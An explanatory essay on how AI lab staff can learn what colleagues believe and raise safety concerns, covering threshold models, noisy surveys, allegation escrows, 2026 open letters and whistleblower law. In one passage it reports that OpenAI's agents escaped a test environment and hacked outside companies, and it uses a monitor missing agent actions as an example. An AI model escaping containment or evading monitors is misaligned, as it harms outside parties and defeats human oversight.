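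Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly, and that makes groups easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people usually obeyed their thresholds but sometimes acted a little early or late. At one of their settings, an employee with a threshold of 2 who sees one signature has a 45% chance of signing anyway, so a gap of one person doesn't stop the letter for long. Small amounts of randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found, especially in larger groups. The randomness could also start a movement in a group with too few people willing to go first. The result in which one mortgage stops the letter is therefore fragile, because it depends on strict assumptions. A group's behaviour is still poor evidence of what its members want. Macy and Evtushenko give the example of 100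 people who would each act if just one other did. They are far more willing to act than the employees with thresholds from 0 to 99, but none of them will act if they all obey their thresholds strictly.

### Why revolutions surprise everyone

In reverse, the example becomes Kuran's explanation of revolutions. One employee's threshold falls from 2 to 1 after a bad meeting with a manager, and a letter that had one signature yesterday has 100 by the end of the week, although nothing visible has changed except her mood.

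Because thresholds depend on preferences that people hide, neither the government nor its opponents can see how close the government is to falling. People may not even know their own thresholds until the protests have begun. In a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran cited a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall came down, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them.

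Afterwards the same events look inevitable. Once opposition is safe, people with real grievances describe them openly, and people who had none have a reason to invent some. Historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could have collected beforehand. Stories about a lab whose staff suddenly turned against a decision call for similar caution, because employees who joined the opposition on the last day may remember having been part of it all along.

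This explanation is hard to prove wrong because, whether or not a revolution happens, researchers can infer afterward that thresholds were low enough or too high. To test the theory, they have to know the thresholds in advance, or at least control how many people move first.

### Tipping in controlled groups

In a 2018 experiment, Damon Centola and colleagues controlled the number of first movers. In ten online groups of 20 to 30 people each, members worked in pairs to name a face in a photograph and were paid if they both gave the same name. Each group soon settled on one name. Participants who were secretly working with the researchers then consistently pushed a different one. The rest of the group switched to the new name where these participants made up about 25% of the group or more, and kept the old name where they made up less.

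This is good evidence that a determined minority can overturn a settled convention, and that the change can be abrupt. But the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate for a lab, because the players did not care which name won and earned money only by matching each other. Lab staff may have strong views on a release and a large financial stake in it, so the share needed to move them could be much higher, or no minority might be enough.

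James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied something closer to a conflict between private preference and public conformity. In their laboratory experiment, payoffs gradually shifted so that the group as a whole would gain by abandoning its old norm, but anyone who moved early paid a penalty for differing from the others. Because the researchers had set the payoffs, they could calculate when each group should tip. The threshold model's predictions of whether a group would abandon the norm were correct in 96% of cases.

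Many groups never abandoned the harmful norm, even though doing so would have made their members better off. This happened even when participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. An intervention that gave members a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups. The result supports the theory under favorable conditions, where payoffs are known and the penalty shrinks as more people change. It also suggests that a harmful norm can persist without anyone at the top enforcing it.

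### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In the experiments so far, joining becomes more attractive as others join. Economists call such choices complements, and call them substitutes when each additional participant makes the next person less willing to join. Many theories of protest assume that decisions to join are complements, but a study in Hong Kong found that they were substitutes.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what percentage of the others in the study they thought planned to go. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students whether they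 had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the study.

Expecting more students to march made people less likely to march themselves. Students who had guessed too low learned that the march was more popular than they had thought. Compared with the uninformed students, they raised their estimates of how many other students would actually turn out by about 4.5 percentage points, and their own turnout was 2.1 points lower. Students who had guessed too high lowered their estimates by about 9.5 points, and their own turnout was 6.4 points higher.

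Very few of the students marched. Among the low guessers, 8 of the 585 who received the figure went, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not. Among the high guessers, it was 18 of 248 compared with 1 of 113. Receiving the figure was therefore associated with lower turnout among low guessers and higher turnout among high guessers, as expected if people treat others' participation as a substitute for their own. However, the finding depends on 37 marchers who reported their own attendance, and the effect on the low guessers is only weakly statistically significant. The most obvious reporting bias would work against the result, because students who wanted to please the researchers would have been more likely to say they marched after hearing that marching was popular.

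Cantoni and colleagues offered three possible reasons. A march needs a certain number of people to be effective, so a student who expects a large crowd may think she isn't needed. The students also believed that the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. And attending a small march shows more commitment than attending a large one, which matters to someone with strongly political friends. The researchers thought that expecting a high turnout was most likely to keep people away in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. In a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat, it may well encourage people to join.

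It also matters who the other participants are. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered randomly selected students payments to attend the 2017 march, which raised their turnout by 10 percentage points. A year later, without payment, these students were still 5 points more likely to march than the others. The lasting effect appeared among students who had been selected along with at least half of the classmates in their subject and year. These students had also made more new political friends, but their political beliefs had hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people may feel less need to march when a crowd of strangers is going, but want to go when their friends go.

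Choices at an AI lab are likely to include both complements, where one person's action makes others more willing to act, and substitutes, where it makes them less willing. Signing a letter is a complement for an employee who fears retaliation, because a company can dismiss three signatories much more easily than 300. Threatening to resign is also a complement, since the lab can replace a few people but may not survive losing most of its researchers. Reporting a flaw in a safety test is more often a substitute, because one good report is enough and each witness can hope that someone else will write it.

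Game theorists call this last problem the volunteer's dilemma, and it gets worse as the number of witnesses grows. Suppose each witness values having the flaw reported at 100 points and the effort of writing the report at minus 20. A lone witness will always report it. Now suppose there are two witnesses who cannot consult each other, and each reports with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between reporting and keeping quiet. The chance that neither reports is then 4%. With ten witnesses, the chance that nobody reports rises to 17%, although all ten want the flaw reported and none fears being alone.

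The same act can change from a complement to other people's acts into a substitute for them as more people take part. If management will take a letter seriously once it has 50 names, the fortieth signature makes the next one more valuable, but the two-hundredth gives a nervous colleague a reason not to sign. An organiser who announces a high count therefore reassures people who were afraid of standing out, but also excuses people who would have signed only because they thought their names were needed.

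## Finding out what staff believe

Anyone at a lab who is planning a letter about a safety worry would like to know how many colleagues share it, and so would a careful manager. Asking openly won't reliably tell them, because people give only the answers they are willing to let others hear. Some methods hide who gave which answer, and others keep each person's name sealed until enough colleagues have come forward. All of these methods depend on staff trusting whoever runs them.

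### Anonymous polls

An anonymous poll takes minutes to run and gives exact counts. Staff can also use it to give their reasons, which matters in a safety review because colleagues can check them. For example, if a tester writes that the grading software skips half the transcripts, a colleague can inspect the software.

Answers to an anonymous poll are hard to trace in a company of thousands but may be easy to trace in a team of six. If three members have argued for release at every meeting and the poll shows three votes for delay, the manager has a good idea how everybody voted. Repeated polls can also reveal who gave an answer. If the number of worried people rises from two to three in the month when a new tester joins, the third is most likely the new tester. Written reasons can identify their author through a turn of phrase or a detail that only one person could have known.

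To protect anonymity, a company can withhold survey results for small groups. But release committees and the teams that test for dangerous abilities are small, so this rule would hide the answers the company most needs. Pooling a small team's answers with those of a larger department makes individuals harder to identify, but it can mix five people who have read the safety test results with 200 who haven't.

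Staff may also doubt the promise of anonymity, since they can't see what the survey software records. One cross-check is to ask them what they have seen happen to others. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of Bangladeshi garment workers in which 20% had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, so the figures need not match, but a gap that wide suggests many victims kept quiet. A lab could ask testers whether they have seen a colleague soften a report.

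### Surveys that add noise

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed protecting people by adding chance to their answers. In one version of his method, each person rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 must answer "yes", and everyone else answers honestly. A "yes" then proves little about any one person, but the researcher can subtract the number of "yes" answers the die should have produced.

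The method's weakness is that nobody can check the die. A frightened employee who rolls a 1 can still answer "no", and if enough people do this, most of the remaining "yes" answers are real and therefore risky to give. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) showed that in theory the method does no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation. It did better than predicted in laboratory experiments, but players' behaviour moved towards the prediction once they could learn from other people's experience, as colleagues can.

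Their preferred method, hard garbling, uses software to randomize the answers instead of having respondents roll a die. The software records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes". In the laboratory, this method worked better than direct questions.

Suppose a lab asks 100 employees whether they have a serious concern about a model, and the software records 20% of the "no concern" answers as "concern". The file shows 36 concerns. The true rate follows from

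true rate = (recorded rate − noise) ÷ (1 − noise) = (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.20

So 20 people are worried. The other 80 said they were not, and the software changed 16 of those answers, which makes 36. If the file leaks and a manager finds an employee's name beside the word "concern", the chance that the employee really expressed one is

0.20 ÷ 0.36 = 0.56

The employee can deny it, and the denial is plausible, because 44% of such records are false.

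People in a small minority get the most protection. If only 5% of staff are worried, a recorded concern is real 21% of the time. If 60% are worried, it is real 88% of the time, but worried employees are then in the majority.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. In the example above, chance alone could easily move it from 20% to anywhere between 11% and 29%. In a team of ten with two worried members, the margin is about 28 percentage points either way, which makes the result useless. The software would also change nobody's answer 17% of the time. Safely Report's *Garbling*, the guide to an open-source survey tool, therefore recommends changing a fixed number of answers in each group, such as exactly two in every ten. This makes the count far more accurate but weakens the protection, and a team of ten can't have both an accurate count and strong protection. If four records in a team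 of ten show concern and everyone knows that the software forced only two, at least two of the concerns are real.

### What noise did in a garment factory

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers phoned workers from two factories outside working hours and completed 2,245 surveys. They asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. For the others, the system forced two in every ten answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained that at least one in five workers would be recorded as making a complaint whatever they said.

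| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. The increases already exclude the false complaints that the system added.

The researchers also tried leaving out the questions about a worker's team and supervisor, which should have made answers harder to trace. Neither this nor a friendly chat beforehand had a clear effect. Every worker had received a strong promise of confidentiality. So a lab whose staff distrust its anonymous poll may not gain much by no longer asking which team they are on. The comparison is imperfect, because the interviewers phoned workers on numbers the employer had supplied, so nobody could have felt anonymous.

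Workers may have responded to the reassuring script rather than to the noise itself, because the interviewer told the noise group that the system made it safe to report a problem. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they had some evidence against it. They also asked everyone, without noise, whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave, another sensitive question, and the two groups gave similar answers. If the script had made people more trusting, the noise group should have reported more obstruction too. A follow-up trial, which Boudreau (2026) registered as *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, compares high and low rates of noise and has a target sample of 5,377 workers.

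Noisy answers limit what an employer can do to an individual. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that a noisy complaint could justify sending a manager on a training course or reviewing their work more thoroughly, but that dismissal would need further investigation. This is less of a problem for a lab deciding on a release, because it needs to know how many of its reviewers are worried and doesn't need their names.

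The lab does need to know why testers are worried, and a yes-or-no answer can't convey that. If 12 of 60 testers report a serious concern, the lab learns that it should look again, but not where to look. Unlike the question in Bangladesh about whether a supervisor hit someone, this one calls for a judgement rather than a fact, and a tester who wants a delay for any reason can report a serious concern at no risk. False accusations caused a small but lasting bias in Chassang and Zehnder's experiments, where players knew the truth. The bias could be larger when the question is about an opinion.

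### Sealed warnings

A person with a specific accusation needs to give details, which a noisy survey can't collect. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes a different kind of protection for such people. It starts from a familiar pattern in sexual harassment cases, in which one victim hesitates for a long time before speaking and several others follow within days. The first accuser faces the attack on her credibility by herself, and can't know whether anyone will support her.

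In an allegation escrow, the victim gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if a set number of others accuse the same person. Until then, nobody reads it. She doesn't know whether she is the first to complain or the one who triggers the release, so she can't be sure she is taking the first accuser's risk.

Keeping accusations sealed also makes them better evidence. Once an accusation is public, later accusers may be copying it, or the news may have led them to reinterpret what happened to them. Unless they colluded, people who deposit accusations in secret can't have copied one another, so their agreement isn't the result of a cascade.

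Many reports held in escrow are never matched. Callisto, a non-profit whose escrow for reports of sexual assault served 13 American universities, reported that 10% of its escrowed records had matched between 2015 and 2018 (its year-three report gives 15% for the last school year). In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that when a team had one worker willing to report sexual harassment, it had a second only 8% of the time. For threats, the figure was 17%. They concluded that a rule requiring two accusers would miss most cases. They probably underestimated how often a team had a second worker willing to report, because their estimates are based on about seven workers per team and the average team had 53.

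An escrow can also make things worse if people deposit complaints that they would otherwise have made openly. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors complain directly at any time. They expected escrows to help most where victims currently stay silent and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing.

Staff also need a reason to trust the intermediary. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) points out that people may not use an escrow run by their own company to accuse someone with the power to put pressure on it. One person willing to use the escrow is not enough, because a match needs a second person who also trusts it.

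At an AI lab, an escrow would suit a complaint about repeated conduct, such as a manager who pressures testers to soften their reports. Several testers would have seen it, each would hesitate to go first, and a delay of a few weeks would do limited harm. An escrow would work badly for an urgent technical danger. If one engineer finds that a monitoring system misses a whole class of attacks, and the only other person who has noticed is on holiday, the warning sits unread while the company releases the model. A lab could reduce this risk by having the intermediary ask each depositor after a few days whether to forward the warning anyway.

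### Signing only if others do

A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect, or becomes public, only once enough others have made it. It works like the escrow, but for people who want to act together.

Suppose 100 employees each want to sign a letter asking for a delay, but only if at least 30 others sign too. If the list is open, nobody signs first, so it stays empty. An organiser could instead keep the names secret and promise to publish them only once 31 people have signed. Employees could then sign without the risk of being named on a short list, and the letter could reach 31 signatures.

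The organiser can also ask employees to secretly submit their names and thresholds, meaning how many others must sign before they will. In the earlier example, the letter stopped at one signature because a mortgage had raised one employee's threshold from 1 to 2. If all 100 employees do this, the organiser can publish all 100 names without anyone changing their mind, because each signer would have 99 others. The list still wouldn't show how much each signer supports the letter. The employee who would sign only alongside 99 others may agree with it and be frightened, or may care little about it and dislike being the last one missing.

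This works only if staff trust that their names will stay sealed until the letter has enough signatures to be published. Suppose an employee values being on a published letter at 10 points, thinks it has a 30% chance of getting enough signatures, and would lose 15 points if her manager saw her name on an unfinished list. If she puts the chance of a leak at 10%, she expects to gain 3 points and lose 1.5, so she signs. At 25%, she expects to lose 3.75 points, which is more than she expects to gain, so she doesn't sign.

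*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 May 2026, proposes using this method for a much bigger commitment than signing a letter. Researchers would pledge to "walk away" from work on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab did the same. They could take leave, or turn up and work only on safety. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers would first answer a survey about what would make them willing to join. A website would then collect real names, keep them sealed until the condition was met, and show a running count for each lab under labels such as "Org. A".

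The proposal doesn't specify K or N. The website would have to confirm that each person worked at a lab without alerting the lab, and its author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Participants could lose their jobs and any visas that depend on them. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing a job.

One reader objected that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it less than hoped. The reader also estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long stoppage would fail without staff from xAI. The author replied that labs were still generally thought to need their researchers, but agreed that the researchers' influence might be shrinking. The author also pointed out that xAI and Meta were on the list.

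Requiring all seven labs to reach N addresses the worry about rivals but makes the pledge much harder to trigger. If each lab independently had an 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 21%. Dropping the Chinese labs from the requirement would raise the odds but weaken the assurance that no other lab was racing ahead.

The author also argued that a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act and that governments could not leave the industry to regulate itself. A low count would be weak evidence of this, because people could equally have distrusted the website, feared for their visas or never heard of the plan. Even a full pledge would only be a forecast of a walkout, since each signer would still have to decide on the day whether to take part, whereas someone who signs a letter has nothing more to do.

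### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Staff at several labs signed two large open letters in 2026. The first came out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI in late February. In the letter, employees of those two companies asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same uses.

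The letter's signatories were trying to create common knowledge, in almost the textbook sense, and the letter explained this purpose unusually clearly. According to the passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted, the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would yield first, which could succeed only while employees did not know "where the others stand".

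Signers had to verify their employment but could stay anonymous. Lee (2026) reported that the letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. It also reported that about half the signers had given their names and that the organisers were unaffiliated with the companies. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost 1,000.

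The totals alone can't show whether the signature count quadrupled in about two weeks through a threshold process or because people who would have signed on the first day heard about the letter at different times. They also don't show majority support. Google had about 187,000 employees, so 400 signatures were about 0.2% of its staff, although most of those employees had nothing to do with AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

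The second letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had shaken even Sam Altman, who said the company might "have to pace the rate of AI development".

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that labs could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, perhaps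 because of the regulatory climate.

A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 867 with names and 267 with only an employer. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The website later showed 1,171, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave a total of 1,224 a day after the launch. He also reproduced Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July.

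| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists the company as an employer, including sales and office staff. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the 199 signatures seem to come from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business. Researchers probably signed at higher rates than other staff. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed.

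Some signatories explained themselves in public comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need ways to coordinate. He said labs should start designing them without waiting for the government. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see a consensus across labs. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find, a view his colleagues might never have guessed from his work.

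But the comments also show that people who signed the same sentence disagreed a great deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was. Another OpenAI signatory was against stopping. The signatories also included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over its handling of the risks, and Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. In July it became common knowledge that all these people accepted the same mild request, but nobody could tell from the list how many of them wanted a slowdown.

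### What the signatures prove

Signing the July statement was fairly safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Consistent with this, 24% of signatures were anonymous on the first day, compared with about half in February, when signers were pressing their own leaders to defy the government. About half were also anonymous on the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which a much smaller group, mostly current and former OpenAI staff, asked companies not to retaliate against critics (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). Fear of employers could explain the difference, but so could the mix of companies, since almost half of July's signers worked at Anthropic, whose staff had no part in the February letter.

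A chief executive's signature can also create pressure to sign, and an employee with no strong view may add their name to please the boss. But strong pressure would have produced more than one signature for every ten Anthropic employees.

It is harder to tell what the 96% of staff who did not sign believe. Some will have disagreed. Others will have been on holiday, avoided petitions on principle or thought the text too weak. Others will have seen no need to add their names, like the students who skipped Hong Kong's march when they expected a larger crowd. The letter therefore shows that at least 1,134 people at these companies were willing to back preparations for a slowdown, and hundreds or thousands more may have agreed.

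Mowshowitz was encouraged by the result, which he thought was strong evidence that support for controlling the pace of AI was greater than people had believed. He credited the letter's wording. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, chose "pace" over "pause" or "stop", and didn't name the worst dangers, so people could sign even if they agreed on little beyond the next step. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, became more optimistic about the choices people would make, largely because of the letter.

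Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, was glad the statement existed but criticised it clause by clause for what it avoided. It opens by saying that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares objected that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that engineers who held such views about a bridge would close it at once. He argued that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacks when a signatory meant machines that replace humanity. He also disliked "pace", and thought that since the sentence already said society "may need" an option, it could have named the option of stopping before automated research ran out of control.

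Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that sentence but believed that far fewer people would have signed it with the word "stop". This claim about what lab employees think can't be tested from the letter, because everybody signed the same text. If 1,000 of the signers would also have accepted "stop", the drafters gave up clarity for few extra signatures. If only 200 would have, the drafters needed the softer wording to get a large list, and the list overstates how many people share Soares's alarm.

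A noisy survey could ask staff about each wording separately: whether governments should build the tools, whether labs should slow down if their rivals do, and whether they should stop now. It would include people who never sign petitions, and signatories would have no reason to settle on the weakest sentence they could all accept. But it wouldn't put anyone's name behind the answers. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said credible public signals were useful because officials know they can't judge the issues themselves and need cover to act. Another doubted that the letter would influence the US government, and thought employees' letters worked when they pressured their own management, as OpenAI's staff had done in 2023.

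## Raising a concern and bearing the cost

People who sign a letter with a thousand colleagues share the risk of speaking, but an employee who finds a specific danger usually starts alone and has to choose whom to tell. Suppose an engineer discovers that the software monitoring her lab's AI agents doesn't cover anything they do through one common tool. She can tell her manager, file a formal report, write to the board, go to a regulator or an outside evaluator, speak publicly, or resign. Going outside the lab brings in people it doesn't control, but she can't undo that step and is more likely to lose her job over it.

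In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished voice, which means trying to change an organisation by complaining, from exit, which means leaving it. Managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave. But the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and then few are left to complain. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad although shippers could switch to lorries, because the most demanding shippers, who would have complained, switched. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people try voice for longer before they leave.

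### Telling a manager

A manager may be able to fix the problem the same day, or explain why it isn't one, perhaps because a second system covers the tool and the engineer didn't know. Telling the manager is the least risky step, though the engineer may get a reputation as a difficult colleague, and a manager who built the faulty software has reason to play down the problem. The engineer should follow up with a short email setting out what she found, what the manager promised and by when.

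Many people never raise their concerns. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled at least once keeping an important concern from a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that a rule against retaliation solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't help someone who expects her manager to listen and then do nothing.

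Morrison and Milliken proposed in 2000 that managers who dislike bad news, or who assume that staff complain out of self-interest, tend to make decisions among themselves and create few ways for criticism to reach them. In their account, employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, even if they have never tried it.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson examined these beliefs in four studies published together in 2011, starting with interviews of about 190 people at a large technology company. Employees followed rules nobody had taught them. They avoided embarrassing the boss in public, going over the boss's head, or criticising anything the boss might have helped create. They thought they needed solid data or a ready solution before speaking up, and they expected speaking up to hurt their careers. Some of the fear came from old stories about someone who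 spoke up in a meeting and was then gone from the company.

The belief that people need solid data before raising a concern is especially harmful in safety work, because the first signs of a dangerous flaw are rarely solid. A manager can weaken this belief by asking for tentative concerns and reporting back on what came of them.

### Filing a formal report

If the manager does nothing, an employee can use a formal channel to take the concern to someone whose job is to answer it. In a 2020 study of more than a million internal reports from American public companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so this doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, but it is evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of trouble.

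The engineer's main risks are delay and exposure. If only two people understand the monitoring software, an anonymous report about it won't hide who wrote it. She should keep the text of the report, its reference number and the date of each reply, as far as the company's rules on confidential material allow.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has one of the most developed channels for technical disagreement. An employee who thinks an established agency position is wrong first discusses it informally with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion", a written statement of the agency's position, the employee's objection and the likely consequences of leaving the position unchanged. If the filing qualifies, a three-person panel reviews it. The panel's members must not have worked on the decision, and one comes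 from a list the employee supplies. The panel writes a report, and a senior manager decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official and ask the agency to publish the file. A separate process lets staff attach a written objection to a document before managers sign it.

Michael Peck, a senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could survive shaking from newly studied earthquake faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014 and again on appeal. The plant ran throughout, because filing an opinion doesn't suspend the decision. Peck did get a reasoned written answer from people who had not made the original decision, and outsiders could read both sides.

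The procedure has been less successful at protecting the people who use it. In the NRC's own 2018 study of reprisals, some employees who had raised differing views believed that doing so had damaged their careers, and their colleagues had noticed. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical flaw in nearly all American nuclear plants petitioned the agency as private citizens instead of using the procedure.

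A lab could copy the NRC's panel, the member nominated by the objector and the written answer, but it would have to change the timing, because NRC cases take months and a lab may release a model within weeks. If every objection stopped a release, any employee would have a veto. A lab could instead give the panel three days to decide whether an objection is serious enough to hold the release while the panel finishes its work.

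### Going to the board

Only the board can overrule the chief executive, so it is the natural place for a complaint about the chief executive. But directors meet rarely and depend on executives for information, and they may hand the complaint back to those same executives. The engineer should write a complaint that a director can understand without her help, attach the earlier replies, and note who received it and when.

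Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent board members a memo criticising the company's security against theft by foreign governments. By his account, the personnel department then warned him about the memo. OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. The Decoder reported that nobody outside the company knew what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said his alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

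### Regulators, evaluators and the press

A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, an outside evaluator can check a technical claim that a regulator might not understand, and a journalist can make the claim hard to ignore. People who raise concerns with them under their own names often suffer for it, at least in cases of fraud.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

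That group was at most a few dozen people, all of whom had exposed something big enough to become a public scandal. An accountant whose boss quietly corrected the books would not have been in the sample. So 82% overstates the risk of reporting in general, but it is a reasonable guide to the risk for someone about to accuse a large company by name.

Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards matter. Employees revealed 41% of fraud cases in health care, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Neither California's AI law nor the European Union's offers such a reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission does pay for some tips, which could include evidence that a lab misled investors about safety.

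The main AI-specific protections differ in whom they cover and whom an employee may tell.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
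| EU whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security flaws that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, Congress or the company |

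SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief directors every quarter. If a dispute over retaliation reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

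The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The engineer might struggle to show that a gap in monitoring poses a risk that large. She would have a stronger case if the lab had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework, because breaking that promise can violate the act. A salesperson who saw the same gap would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does not list journalists or private evaluators among the people an employee may tell.

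The European directive protects someone who goes public if their earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It covers breaches of law, so it may not protect someone who reports something dangerous but legal, and it is unclear whether it covers an American lab's staff in San Francisco. The American bill would protect more people than SB 53 and stop companies from making staff sign these rights away, but Congress has not passed it.

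An employee considering any of these steps should see a lawyer first. She should keep a copy of what she sends and proof that it arrived. Taking files she has no right to take can give the company a genuine reason to dismiss her. Before talking to an evaluator as part of her job, she should get written confirmation of what she may share. Before speaking to the press, she should separate what she saw from what she fears and reread every agreement she has signed.

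### The price of leaving OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

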